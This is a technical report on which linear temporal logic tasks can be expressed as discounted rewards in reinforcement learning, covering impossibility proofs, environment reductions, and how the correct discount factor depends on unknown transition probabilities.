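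The agent can also receive its reward on arrival if the amount offsets the discounting. A reward of γ^(H−k) for arriving at step k has a discounted value of γ^k · γ^(H−k) = γ^H, the same for every k. A reward machine can store all the amounts because the deadline allows only finitely many values of k. Without a deadline, the rewards would have to grow without limit, as in the previous section.

The translation shrinks the differences between policies' values by a factor of γ^H, which is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ when γ = 0.99 and H = 1000. If one policy satisfies the task with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, their discounted values differ by 0.000013. In the bound for Q-learning from the first section, the number of samples grows with 1/η², where η is the permitted error. To distinguish policies as well as it could without the factor, the learner must multiply η by γ^H too, which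 multiplies the bound by about 500 million. Multiplying the rewards by 23,000 would restore the differences to their original size, but it would magnify the random error in the estimates just as much.

Raising γ is more effective. At γ = 0.999, the factor γ^H is 0.37. The Q-learning bound also contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which becomes 10,000 times larger, but the bound still falls by a factor of about 7,000. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by translating finitary formulas into an undiscounted sum of rewards over H steps. They can then give the reward as soon as the automaton accepts, because the timing of the reward no longer matters.

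A designer could also add a deadline to a task that doesn't have one, but this changes the task. In the four-state environment with p1 = 0.9 and q = 0.001, action a2 is certain to reach the goal eventually, but it leaves the waiting state within 1,000 steps only 63 percent of the time. With that deadline, a1 is the better choice. A deadline of 2,302 waiting steps or more makes a2 better again, but if q is 0.0001, the deadline must be about ten times as long. No deadline is long enough for every q above zero. The new task can be translated exactly, but how well it matches F goal depends on the unknown dynamics.

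### Runs that can always still change their outcome

No discounted reward equals the truth value of a formula that is not finitary. A discounted reward depends very little on the distant future. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, express this as uniform continuity: for every ε there is a number of steps such that two runs that agree for that long have discounted rewards at most ε apart. A formula's truth value can only be 0 or 1, so it is uniformly continuous only if a fixed number of steps determines it. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that a set of runs has a continuous 0/1 indicator exactly when a prefix of bounded length determines membership. The LTL formulas that define such sets are the finitary ones.

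This makes it plausible that only finitary formulas can be translated, but doesn't prove it. A translation only has to produce the right optimal policies, and its values may differ from the satisfaction probabilities. A proof requires, for each formula that isn't finitary, an environment in which every discounted reward leads to a wrong policy.

Yang and colleagues supply the main ingredient, which they call an uncommittable word. A word here is a sequence of labels. Take four finite words w_a, w_b, w_c and w_d, and compare

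- the loop: w_a once, then w_b repeated forever,
- the exits: w_a once, w_b repeated i times, then w_c once and w_d repeated forever, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The loop is an uncommittable accepting word if staying in it forever satisfies the formula but every exit violates the formula, and an uncommittable rejecting word if the reverse holds. In both cases, leaving the loop can still change the outcome after any number of rounds.

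For F goal, "no goal" repeated forever is an uncommittable rejecting word, because the agent can still reach the goal after any number of steps. For G ¬danger, "no danger" repeated forever is an uncommittable accepting word, because the agent can still enter the danger zone after any number of steps. Repeating w_d forever at the end matters for formulas such as F G upright. A pendulum that falls once and then stays upright forever still satisfies this formula, but one that falls and stays down violates it, no matter how long it was upright before. "Upright" repeated forever is therefore an uncommittable accepting word, with "down" as w_d. "Down" repeated forever is an uncommittable rejecting word for the same formula, since a pendulum that has been down for any length of time can still swing up and stay there.

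A finitary formula has no uncommittable words, because its truth value is fixed after H labels. Yang and colleagues prove that every other LTL formula has at least one. They show that a formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable accepting word, and a formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable rejecting word. The finitary formulas are those in both classes, so every other formula is outside at least one.

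The proof uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite automaton that reads an infinite word and accepts or rejects it depending on which states it visits infinitely often. Every LTL formula has such an automaton. If no reachable accepting cycle had a path to a rejecting cycle, any run that entered an accepting cycle would be certain to satisfy the formula, so the formula would belong to the guarantee class. The automaton for a formula outside that class therefore has a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. The labels on the path to the accepting cycle form w_a, those on the accepting cycle w_b, those on the path between the cycles w_c, and those on the rejecting cycle w_d. The proof for formulas outside the safety class is the same with accepting and rejecting cycles swapped.

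### Why no other formula has a translation

No published work seems to state which individual formulas can be translated into discounted reward. The theorem of Alur and colleagues covers reachability and safety, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* cites it as showing that LTL as a whole has no translation. Yang and colleagues distinguish finitary formulas from others to show which ones a learner can master with a PAC guarantee. Their theorem doesn't directly show which formulas can be translated, because a PAC algorithm for the reward would only find a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward, and the definition of a translation allows such a policy to be bad for the formula. The following argument is this report's own and is based on their lemma about uncommittable words.

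Take any formula that isn't finitary, and words w_a, w_b, w_c and w_d as in the definition. Build an environment whose states carry these labels. At first the agent has no choice and passes through w_a and then w_b once. In the last state of this stretch, it chooses between two actions:

- **a1** leads, with probability 1/2 each, to the exit (w_c once, then w_d forever) or to a permanent loop that repeats w_b forever.
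- **a2** leads to a second loop that also repeats w_b, but after each round the agent moves to the exit with probability q.

The agent makes this choice only once, and every possible run is either the loop or one of the exits from the definition. If q is positive, an agent that picks a2 takes the exit sooner or later with probability 1. If q is zero, it never does. The satisfaction probabilities are therefore:

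| Type of uncommittable word | a1 | a2 if q = 0 | a2 if q > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting, as for F goal | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Accepting, as for G ¬danger | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

For any reward machine and any γ below 1, the value of a1 doesn't depend on q, and the value of a2 is continuous in q, as the previous section showed for every fixed policy.

The rest of the argument follows the proofs for reachability and safety. If the word is rejecting, a correct reward must make a1 worth strictly more than a2 at q = 0, and therefore also at some small positive q. But at that q, a2 is certain to satisfy the formula, while a1 satisfies it only with probability 1/2.

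If the word is accepting, a correct reward must give a2 a strictly higher value than a1 at q = 0. Action a2 then still has the higher value for some small positive q, even though a2 is then certain to violate the formula and a1 would satisfy it half the time.

So an LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation into discounted reward if and only if it is finitary. This also holds for bounded rewards that depend on the whole history. For each formula that isn't finitary and each such reward, there are dynamics under which a reward-optimal policy falls 1/2 short of the best satisfaction probability.

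For example, in the patrol task G F gate, let w_b mean "at the gate" and w_d "away from the gate". With a2, the robot stays at the gate, but at each step it has probability q of breaking down and never returning. With a1, it has an even chance of staying at the gate forever or never coming back. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends at the gate, the two actions have the same values as in the safety example from the previous section. At γ = 0.99, the robot therefore chooses a2 whenever q is below about 0.01, even though the patrol is then certain to end eventually unless q is zero.

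Even if the support of P is known, none of these formulas can be translated. To see this, let a1 lead to the exit with some probability p1 between 0 and 1, and add a second way out of the a2 loop. After each round of the loop, the agent moves to the exit with probability qr, to the permanent loop with probability q(1 − r), and otherwise stays for another round. The agent then eventually takes the exit with probability p1 under a1 and r under a2, however small q is. The proof from the previous section therefore applies, with the exit and the permanent loop replacing the goal and the dead end (or the other way round if the word is accepting).

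A formula that has no general translation can still be translated for particular environments. If no state is labeled "goal", every policy is equally good for F goal, so any reward is correct. A more useful example is a delivery robot whose battery lasts at most 500 steps and can't be recharged. If the state includes the battery level and the designer knows that this level falls at every step, then F delivered is true on exactly the same runs as "delivered within 500 steps". A reward of 1 at step 500 for a completed delivery is then correct for all transition probabilities consistent with the battery limit.

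## Does it help to add memory and randomness to the environment?

Changing the environment along with the reward doesn't help if the designer knows nothing about the dynamics P, because the only LTL formulas with an exact discounted reward are still the finitary ones. It does help a great deal, at least in principle, when the designer knows the support of P.

The translations in the previous sections changed only the reward. Most published methods for LTL also change the environment by combining it with an automaton, adding states, or ending runs at random. Alur and colleagues call such a change a reduction and define which changes a learner can carry out without knowing P.

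### What a reduction may change

A step-wise sampling-based reduction takes the same input as a translation: the states, actions, initial state, labels and formula. It returns a reward specification, a new environment with its own finite sets of states and actions, and a function f that turns each policy for the new environment into a policy for the real one. The new environment's transition probabilities inevitably depend on P, but the designer has to fix everything else without seeing P.

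The learner must still be able to simulate the new environment, and all it has is the simulator of the real one. Each new state x therefore contains a real state β(x), which records where the real environment currently is. When the agent takes action b in x, the simulation runs as follows:

1. With a fixed probability that may depend on x and b, the simulator skips the real environment. It then moves to a new state x′ with the same real state as x. Let q₁(x, b, x′) be the probability of this move.
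2. Otherwise it draws a real action a from a fixed distribution α(x, b), calls step(a) and receives a real state s′.
3. It then draws a new state x′ that contains s′. Let q₂(x, b, a, x′) be the probability of not skipping, times the probability of drawing x′ after a and s′.

The new transition probabilities are therefore

P̄(x, b, x′) = q₁(x, b, x′) + Σ_a α(x, b)(a) · q₂(x, b, a, x′) · P(β(x), a, β(x′)).

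The simulator never has to evaluate this formula, because calling step(a) already produces s′ with the right probability. "Step-wise" refers to the limit of one real step per simulated step. Alur and colleagues add that the simulator may reset the real environment in the middle of a simulated run.

A reduction preserves optimality if, for every P, f maps every policy that is optimal for the new reward in the new environment to one that is optimal for the formula in the real environment. A translation is the special case in which the two environments are the same and f leaves every policy unchanged.

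The best-known reduction is the product MDP, which adds memory. Its states are pairs (s, u) of a real state and an automaton state. Each simulated step takes one real step and then updates u according to the label of the new real state. For the task of stopping at a petrol station exactly once, the automaton has three states, which stand for no visit so far, one visit, and more than one. A policy for the product can depend on u, for example by driving to the station only if u is "no visit so far". The function f turns it into a policy for the real environment that tracks u in its own memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* notes that each policy satisfies the task with the same probability in the product as in the real environment.

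If u is the state of a reward machine, the reward depends only on the current pair and the next one, so the product turns any reward machine into an ordinary reward function. A product by itself therefore achieves nothing that a reward machine could not, and the impossibility proof for F goal already covers all reward machines. In the four-state environment of that proof, a product would add no information, because the agent can never leave the goal and so the current state already shows whether the agent has reached it.

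Alur and colleagues also give a reduction that adds randomness. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 in some states and 0.99 in others, so that a reward counts for the product of the factors of all states visited before it. Most algorithms accept only one factor. The new environment uses 0.99 everywhere. At each step from a state with factor 0.9, it jumps with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99 = 1/11 to a sink, a state without rewards that the agent can never leave. If it doesn't jump, it multiplies the reward for that step by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. The expected reward for the step stays the same, because 10/11 · 1.1 = 1. Later rewards count for 0.99 · 10/11 = 0.9 of their value, as they should. Each policy therefore has the same value as before, and the simulator needs only a biased coin. (Strictly speaking, the definition requires one copy of the sink for each real state, or a reset on entering it.)

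Random jumps can therefore have the same effect as a different discount factor. Several methods for LTL use this to apply one of two discount factors depending on the state, and they have a parameter whose correct value depends on P. Alur and colleagues asked whether some other way of using extra states and random jumps could work for every P.

### Robust and fragile tasks

Their negative answer comes from comparing how small errors in P affect discounted rewards and LTL formulas. Two environments are δ-close if they have the same states, actions, initial state and labels, and each transition probability differs by at most δ. A specification is *robust* if, for every environment M and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every policy optimal in an environment δ-close to M is within ε of optimal in M. A learner with a robust specification can estimate P, plan as if the estimate were exact,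 and still get a nearly optimal policy.

Discounted reward is robust. This result is known as the simulation lemma, and Littman and colleagues credit it to a 1998 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. It follows from the continuity bound in the section on reachability. If two environments are δ-close, one can run them side by side so that their next states differ with probability at most |S|δ/2 at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of any policy then differs by at most |S|δ/(2(1 − γ)²). In the worst case, the estimate makes the chosen policy look better by this amount and the truly best policy look worse by the same amount. The loss is therefore at most

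|S|δ/(1 − γ)².

Safety tasks are not robust to small changes in transition probabilities. In an example by Littman and colleagues, the agent should stay in a good state forever. Action a1 keeps it there with probability p1 at each step, and a2 with probability p2. If p1 = 1 and p2 < 1, only always taking a1 is certain to satisfy the task. If p1 then falls slightly below 1, every policy is certain to fail eventually, so all are equally good. Always taking a2 is then optimal, although it is certain to fail in the original environment.

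This example doesn't rule out a reduction, because a1 is optimal in both environments and a reduction that always led to a1 would be correct. Alur and colleagues therefore modified the example so that the two environments have no good policy in common. In the modified example, the agent begins in a safe start state.

- **a1** keeps the agent in the start state with probability 1 − δ and otherwise leads to a danger zone.
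- **a2** leads to the danger zone with probability 1 − δ and otherwise to a refuge, where the agent is safe forever.

The agent can never leave the danger zone. Write M₀ for the environment with δ = 0 and M_δ for one with a positive δ. The satisfaction probabilities are:

| Environment | a1 at every step | a2 at once |
|---|---|---|
| M₀ | 1 | 0 |
| M_δ | 0 | δ |

In M_δ, an agent that keeps taking a1 ends up in the danger zone with probability 1, so it can succeed only by taking a2. Each step of delay multiplies its chance of success by 1 − δ. However small δ is, the only optimal behaviour in M_δ is therefore to take a2 immediately, which is the worst possible choice in M₀.

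By contrast, an agent maximizing the discounted reward from the earlier safety example (1 for every safe step, γ = 0.99) keeps taking a1 in M_δ with δ = 0.001, as it would in M₀.

### Why no robust reduction exists

In practice, a learner finds only nearly optimal policies for the reward. A policy that is slightly worse for the reward could be terrible for the formula, so preserving the exact optimum is not enough. Alur and colleagues call a reduction robust if, for every P and every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that f turns every policy within ε′ of optimal for the reward into a policy within ε of optimal for the formula. The tolerance ε′ may depend on P. A robust reduction also preserves optimality, because an exactly optimal policy for the reward is within ε′ of optimal for every ε′, so f turns it into a policy that is within ε of optimal for the formula for every ε.

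The theorem states that no robust step-wise sampling-based reduction turns a safety specification into a robust specification for which optimal policies always exist. Discounted rewards meet both conditions. The proof starts from the assumption that such a reduction exists.

M₀ and M_δ differ only in P, which the designer doesn't know, so the reduction returns the same new states, reward and f for both. The new environments, N₀ and N_δ, differ only in their transition probabilities. These differ by at most δ, because the formula for P̄ multiplies P by numbers that are at most 1 and averages over actions.

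Let ε be any number below 1. Because the reduction is robust, there is an ε′ such that f turns every policy within ε′ of optimal in N₀ into one within ε of optimal in M₀. Because the reward is robust, there is a δ small enough that every optimal policy in N_δ is within ε′ of optimal in N₀. Let π be an optimal policy in N_δ. Then f(π) is within ε of optimal in M₀, so it satisfies the task there with positive probability. But f(π) must also be optimal in M_δ, so it takes a2 at once and therefore satisfies the task in M₀ with probability 0, which is a contradiction.

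The same proof works for reachability. It also works if the simulator may take up to a fixed number of real steps per simulated step. It doesn't apply to limit-average rewards, which are not robust themselves.

### Reductions that preserve only the exact optimum

The theorem leaves open whether a reduction could preserve exactly optimal policies without being robust. Alur and colleagues posed this as Open Problem 2 for both discounted and limit-average rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solved the limit-average case in 2024 with a construction that works for every formula. The discounted case seems to have no published answer, but the argument here shows that the answer is no.

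The new environment has finitely many states and actions, so it has only finitely many policies that are deterministic and memoryless, meaning that they always take the same action in the same state. For any discounted reward, at least one of these policies is optimal. (If the reward comes from a reward machine, the machine's state can become part of the environment's state through a product.)

Let g be the gap between the best value these policies achieve in N₀ and the next lower value. By the simulation lemma, we can choose δ so small that every optimal policy in N_δ loses less than g in N₀. Let π be a deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal in N_δ. Any such policy that is suboptimal in N₀ loses at least g there, so π must also be optimal in N₀. (If all the values are equal, π is optimal in N₀ for any δ.) Since the reduction preserves optimality, f(π) must be optimal for safety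 in both M₀ and M_δ, but no such policy exists.

Alur and colleagues needed a robust reduction in their proof because they had shown only that π was nearly optimal in N₀. Given the gap, π must be exactly optimal. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gap to show that an algorithm whose policies get ever closer to optimal must eventually produce only optimal ones.

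The argument applies to every LTL formula that isn't finitary. For each such formula, the previous section gives an environment in which one action is the only right choice at q = 0 and another is the only right choice at every positive q. These environments can replace M₀ and M_δ in the argument. Every finitary formula has a translation, which is already a reduction. So the finitary formulas are again exactly those with an optimality-preserving step-wise reduction to discounted reward.

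The loss can also be large. In M_δ, an agent that wrongly takes a1 loses only δ. In the environments from the previous section, however, one action always succeeds with probability 1/2, and the other succeeds with probability 0 or 1, depending on whether q is zero. By the gap argument, some policy π is optimal for the reward both at q = 0 and at a small positive q, so f(π) chooses between the two actions with the same probabilities in both cases. If it chooses each action with probability 1/2, it loses 1/4 in both cases, and any other probabilities lose more in one of them.

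The argument fails if the new environment may have infinitely many states, because the gap g can then be zero. An exact reduction exists in that case, but it has no practical use. The simulator explores the real environment with random actions. Before each step, it offers the agent a bet on whether the real environment will move to a state s′. The agent receives 1 for a correct "yes", 0 for a wrong "yes", and r for "no" regardless of the outcome. The best answer is "yes" if the transition probability is above r and "no" if it is below r. If the simulator draws r at random from all fractions between 0 and 1, an optimal policy must give the best answer to every bet, and its answers determine each transition probability exactly. The function f can then use these probabilities to compute an optimal policy for the formula.

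This reduction is not robust. An agent that answers wrongly only when r is extremely close to 1 loses almost no reward, but its answers no longer distinguish a probability of 1 from a probability slightly below 1, and M₀ and M_δ differ only in this way.

### Reductions for a known support

M₀ and M_δ have different supports because some transitions are possible only when δ is positive, so the argument doesn't apply to a designer who knows the support. Such a designer still has no translation for any formula that isn't finitary, as the earlier sections showed, but can succeed with a reduction.

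In the environment that ruled out translations of F goal for a known support, a1 reaches the goal with probability p1, while a2 leads to a waiting state. The agent leaves that state with probability q at each step, and when it leaves, it reaches the goal with probability r. Discounted rewards failed because, when q is very small, the rewards that depend on r come too late.

In the new environment, the agent makes a single choice, between "a1" and "a2". Whichever it chooses, the simulator takes a2 and then one more step from the waiting state. If the real environment is still in the waiting state after that, the run ends without a reward. Otherwise the simulator continues according to the agent's choice:

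- If the agent chose a2, it receives 1 if the real environment is now at the goal.
- If the agent chose a1, the simulator resets the real environment and takes a1. The agent receives 1 if this leads to the goal.

The simulator gives both rewards at the same step, so choosing a2 is worth γ²qr and choosing a1 is worth γ²qp1. The unknown q now multiplies both values, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The reward is correct for every p1 and r, every positive q and every γ. At q = 0 both choices are worth 0, and the agent may pick a2 although only a1 can succeed, so the designer has to know that q is positive.

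The same idea works for every LTL formula. As Palasamudram and colleagues explain, the support alone determines the states from which an agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1, and the best satisfaction probability is the best probability of reaching one of these states. In the product MDP, each deterministic memoryless policy reaches them with a probability that a classical formula from graph theory expresses as a fraction, whose numerator and denominator are sums of products of transition probabilities. These fractions can be rewritten with a common denominator, which gives each policy a new numerator. In the new environment, the agent picks one of the policies at the start. The simulator then collects a fixed number of samples of every real action in every reachable state by resetting and following fixed routes, and it gives no reward if a route fails. It uses these samples to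 give a reward of 1 with a probability proportional to the chosen policy's new numerator. The discounted value of choosing a policy is then that policy's satisfaction probability times a positive factor that is the same for all policies.

This construction, also worked out here, is robust because the tolerance ε′ may depend on P. But the common factor can be extremely small. In the example it is γ²q, so at q = 0.000001 the agent has to distinguish values that differ by less than a millionth. The number of choices also grows exponentially with the size of the product, so the construction is impractical for all but tiny environments.

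### Simulated steps of unlimited length

Alur and colleagues also asked (Open Problem 3) whether a robust reduction to discounted reward becomes possible if one simulated step can take any number of real steps. This question also seems to have no published answer. The gap argument settles it in one case but doesn't work in the other.

Suppose first that every simulated step ends with probability 1, whatever P is. Then in M₀, a simulated step finishes within n real steps with probability as close to 1 as desired, if n is large enough. The probabilities of what happens within n real steps depend continuously on P, so when δ is small, the new transition probabilities in M_δ are close to those in M₀. They are therefore still continuous at M₀, and the gap argument rules out such a reduction.

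The gap argument no longer applies if a simulated step may run forever. In the original four-state environment, where the waiting state leads only to the goal, let one simulated step consist of taking a2 and continuing until the agent leaves the waiting state. This step ends at the goal with probability 1 if q is positive, and never ends if q is zero. The probability of reaching the goal in one simulated step therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 0, just as the satisfaction probability does.

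If an endless step counts as a reward of 0, there is even a robust reduction for reachability in general. The agent picks a deterministic memoryless policy, the simulator runs that policy until it reaches the goal, and the agent then receives 1, so the discounted value of each choice equals the policy's probability of reaching the goal. But a learner that tries a2 when q = 0 waits forever, and after a million real steps it still can't tell whether q is zero or just very small. Alur and colleagues warned that simulation could be hard even if such a reduction exists, because nothing bounds the length of a step. They did not specify whether a step may run forever, and the answer to their question depends on this.

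### Broader claims in recent papers

Papers that cite these theorems often describe them more broadly. Palasamudram and colleagues write that Alur and colleagues prove there is no translation from reachability to discounted rewards, "ruling out any reduction between the two problem classes". Chang and Bansal state that no optimality-preserving reduction exists. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* says only that discounted rewards cannot represent safety and reachability exactly.

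Alur and colleagues proved that no translation preserves optimality when the environment stays the same, and that no step-wise reduction is robust. They left open whether a step-wise reduction could preserve the exact optimum. The gap argument rules this out for reductions to finite environments when the support is unknown, so Chang and Bansal's statement is correct in that setting. The phrase "any reduction" is too broad because it includes the constructions for a known support and for steps that may never end.

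Some specifications cannot be solved by reduction to discounted rewards, but limit-average rewards from reward machines can express every LTL formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues' more general conclusion, that some specifications cannot be solved by reduction to reward functions at all, is therefore too broad.

These theorems don't prevent a learner from using discounted rewards as an intermediate tool. Palasamudram and colleagues describe a 2024 method that learns LTL tasks by solving a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. The theorems don't apply to this method because it doesn't use a single fixed γ.

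## Why does the right discount factor depend on the environment?

A discount factor suits an LTL task only if it hardly lowers the value of a success that takes a long time. How long success takes, and how much better the best policy is than the next best, depend on the transition probabilities P. Since 2014, researchers have proposed several rewards for LTL that are proven correct if the discount factor, or a similar parameter, is large enough. In each of these methods, the threshold depends on P, which is unknown.

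The methods all turn the formula into an automaton, combine it with the environment in a product MDP, and derive rewards from the automaton's rule for accepting a run. They differ in which automaton they use and what they reward.

### Rewards from Rabin automata

Sadigh and colleagues made the first attempt in 2014, using a deterministic Rabin automaton. Such an automaton has one or more pairs of transition sets, each made up of a red set and a green set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes red transitions only finitely often and green transitions infinitely often. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as giving each pair its own reward function, with a reward of −R₋ for a red transition, R₊ for a green one and 0 for any other. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies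 the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy that is optimal for that pair's reward also satisfies it with probability 1, provided that the discount factor and the ratio R₋/R₊ are large enough.

A small example refutes the claim. A robot is always in room a or room b and should eventually settle in one of them, which is the formula F G a ∨ F G b. A one-state automaton with two pairs is enough for this task. In one pair a is green and b is red, and in the other the colours are swapped. At the start, a coin toss sends the robot to one of two buildings. In the first it can either stay in a forever or commute between a and b forever, and in the second it can either stay in b forever or commute. A robot that stays put in both buildings satisfies the formula with probability 1. But if a is green, staying in b incurs the penalty R₋ at every step, while commuting earns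 R₊ at every other step, so the robot commutes in the second building whatever the ratio of the rewards and the discount factor. If b is green, it commutes in the first building for the same reason.

Different reward values would not help either. The automaton has only one state, so a reward derived from it can only assign r_a to each step in a and r_b to each step in b. In the first building, staying is worth r_a/(1 − γ) and commuting is worth (r_a + γr_b)/(1 − γ²), so staying is better only if r_a > r_b. In the second building, staying is better only if r_b > r_a. No choice of r_a and r_b meets both conditions, even if the designer knows P exactly.

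*An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proves that some Rabin automata have no correct reward of this kind, whether discounted or limit-average. The obstacle arises because a Rabin condition can accept two behaviours and reject a mixture of them. If staying in a and staying in b are both good, a reward without further memory cannot make alternating between them bad. The result holds even when the reward's parameters can depend on the environment, so the obstacle is not due to the learner's ignorance of P.

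A little extra memory removes the obstacle. In *Alternating Good-for-MDPs Automata*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues turn a Rabin automaton with k pairs into one with k + 1 copies of its states, plus a dead state. The agent starts in a copy that never accepts and chooses when to commit to one of the pairs by moving to that pair's copy. In the example, the robot would commit to "only a from now on" or "only b from now on", and a step in the other room would then lead to the dead state.

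The result is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which most later methods use. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often. It is limit-deterministic if it has nondeterministic choices only before it reaches its accepting part. The agent makes these choices through extra actions called jumps. For F G upright, the agent jumps when it expects the pendulum to stay up from then on. After the jump, every upright step is accepting, and a fall rules out any further accepting steps. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that an agent can't undo a wrong guess but can guess differently in the next training episode.

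### A random exit at accepting steps

After this conversion, every LTL task is to maximise the probability of taking accepting steps infinitely often. In 2019, Hasanbeig and colleagues used an obvious reward, a fixed amount for each accepting step. Alur and colleagues report that when γ is below 1, a policy that maximises the discounted sum of this reward does not always maximise that probability.

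Rewarding each visit favors actions that produce frequent visits. Suppose a patrol robot must keep returning to a gate. Action a1 gives it a 50% chance of staying at the gate forever and a 50% chance of never returning. Action a2 is certain to bring it to the gate every tenth step. The right choice is a2, but with a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 50 for a1 and about 10 for a2. Raising γ doesn't help, because a1 still collects about five times as much when γ is close to 1. Hahn and colleagues used a similar comparison in 2018 to explain why the frequency of reward should not matter.

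In their own method, the simulator ends the run with probability 1 − λ after each accepting step, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when this happens. There is no other reward and no discounting. The agent therefore receives the reward with probability 1 − λⁿ in a run with n accepting steps, and with probability 1 in a run with infinitely many. In the patrol example, a2 now has value 1 and a1 has value 1/2, whatever λ is.

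The guarantee is that for every environment and every formula, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every λ above it, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the exit also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. λ must be above this threshold because a run that will eventually fail can still take many accepting steps first, and each of them gives it a chance to exit with the reward.

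To see what the threshold depends on, let a2 keep the robot at the gate but break it down with probability q after each step, and let a1 again have an even chance of permanent success. Under a2 the robot fails with probability 1 for any positive q, but it reaches the exit first with probability

(1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q)).

For q = 0.001 and λ = 0.99, this is about 0.91, so the agent picks a2, although a1 would succeed half the time. It picks a1 only if λ is above 1/(1 + q), which is 0.909 for q = 0.1, 0.999 for q = 0.001 and 0.999999 for q = 10⁻⁶. Alur and colleagues point out that nobody can pick λ correctly without knowing P.

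If some policy satisfies the task with certainty, however, every λ between 0 and 1 is correct. Such a policy reaches the exit with probability 1, while any policy that might take only finitely many accepting steps reaches it with lower probability. Slow progress does no harm either. In the four-state environment for F goal, the agent takes no accepting steps while it waits, so waiting does not reduce the value of a2, which is 1 for every positive q.

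### What goes wrong without discounting

The random exit has two practical drawbacks. One is that the reward comes late. The agent takes 1/(1 − λ) accepting steps on average before it receives anything, which is a million steps at λ = 0.999999. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, point out that learning then requires long episodes. They propose more frequent rewards, and show that their scheme is equivalent to a discounted reward with a "biased" discount. Alur and colleagues describe a scheme of this type in which the discount factor is below 1 at rewarded steps and exactly 1 at all others. If each accepting step pays 1 and multiplies the weight of everything later by λ, a run with n accepting steps earns

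1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ).

This is a constant times the probability of reaching the exit, so it ranks policies the same way, but the agent no longer has to wait for a lucky coin toss.

The other drawback concerns Q-learning, which looks for values that solve the Bellman equations. These equations require the value of each state to equal the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the next state. If every discount factor is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. With a factor of 1 they can have many. Suppose that in some state the agent can stay where it is or try for the goal, which succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. Without discounting, the value x of this state must satisfy

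x = max(x, 1/2).

The true value is 1/2, but every number above 1/2 is also a solution. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that Q-learning can get stuck at a wrong solution. For instance, if all estimates start at 1, it may be unable to lower any of them.

The method can fail even if all estimates start at 0. The update for "stay" moves its estimate towards the larger of the two estimates in the same state, so it can raise that estimate but never lower it. If the agent's first attempt at the goal succeeds, the estimate for "try" may temporarily rise far above 1/2, and the estimate for "stay" rises towards it. Later failures bring the estimate for "try" back down to 1/2, but the estimate for "stay" remains inflated. The agent then stays forever and never reaches the goal.

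### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues avoid this problem by discounting every step, but by different amounts. Their rule is:

| Step | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| any other | 0 | γ |

A run that consists only of accepting steps is worth exactly 1, because (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · 1 = 1. A run with n accepting steps is worth at most 1 − γ_Bⁿ, so failing runs are worth little if γ_B is close to 1. Successful runs with gaps between accepting steps should still be worth almost 1, which requires the discount during the gaps to be much weaker than the discount at accepting steps. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore make γ_B depend on γ in such a way that

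(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

The choice γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ) meets this condition and gives γ_B = 0.99 when γ = 0.9999. The robot that visits the gate at every tenth step then has a value of about 0.92, above the 0.5 for the action that succeeds half the time. If both factors were 0.99, the robot's value would be only about 0.1.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every memoryless policy in the product MDP approaches its satisfaction probability as γ goes to 1. Only finitely many of these policies are deterministic, so at some γ below 1, those with the highest satisfaction probability have higher values than all the others. The random jumps described in the previous section can replace the two discount factors with one. Alur and colleagues combine these facts to show that, with ordinary discounted reward, every environment and formula has a threshold above which any γ leads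 to an optimal policy. They add that this threshold also depends on P.

With two discount factors, Q-learning has a unique solution to converge to, but waiting again reduces the return. Even a task that a patient agent is certain to complete therefore has a threshold, whereas with the random exit, only tasks that no policy can satisfy with certainty had one.

### The threshold in numbers

In the four-state environment, a1 reaches the goal at once with probability p1, and a2 leads to a waiting state that the agent leaves for the goal with probability q at each step. Under the rule of Bozkurt and colleagues, being in the goal is worth 1, whatever γ_B is. Apart from a factor γ for the first step, which affects both actions equally, a1 is worth p1 and a2 is worth γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)). The agent therefore prefers a2 only if

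γ > p1 / (p1 + (1 − p1)q).

This is the critical discount factor. Some values are:

| q | p1 = 0.5 | p1 = 0.9 | p1 = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.989 | 0.9990 |
| 0.001 | 0.9990 | 0.99989 | 0.99999 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.999999 | 0.9999999 | 0.99999999 |

The wait gets longer down each column. Along each row, the wait stays the same but the rival action becomes almost as good as waiting, so milder discounting is enough to reverse the order of the two actions. For small q, the critical factor is below 1 by roughly q(1 − p1)/p1, so this gap shrinks in proportion to both the speed of success and the advantage of the better action.

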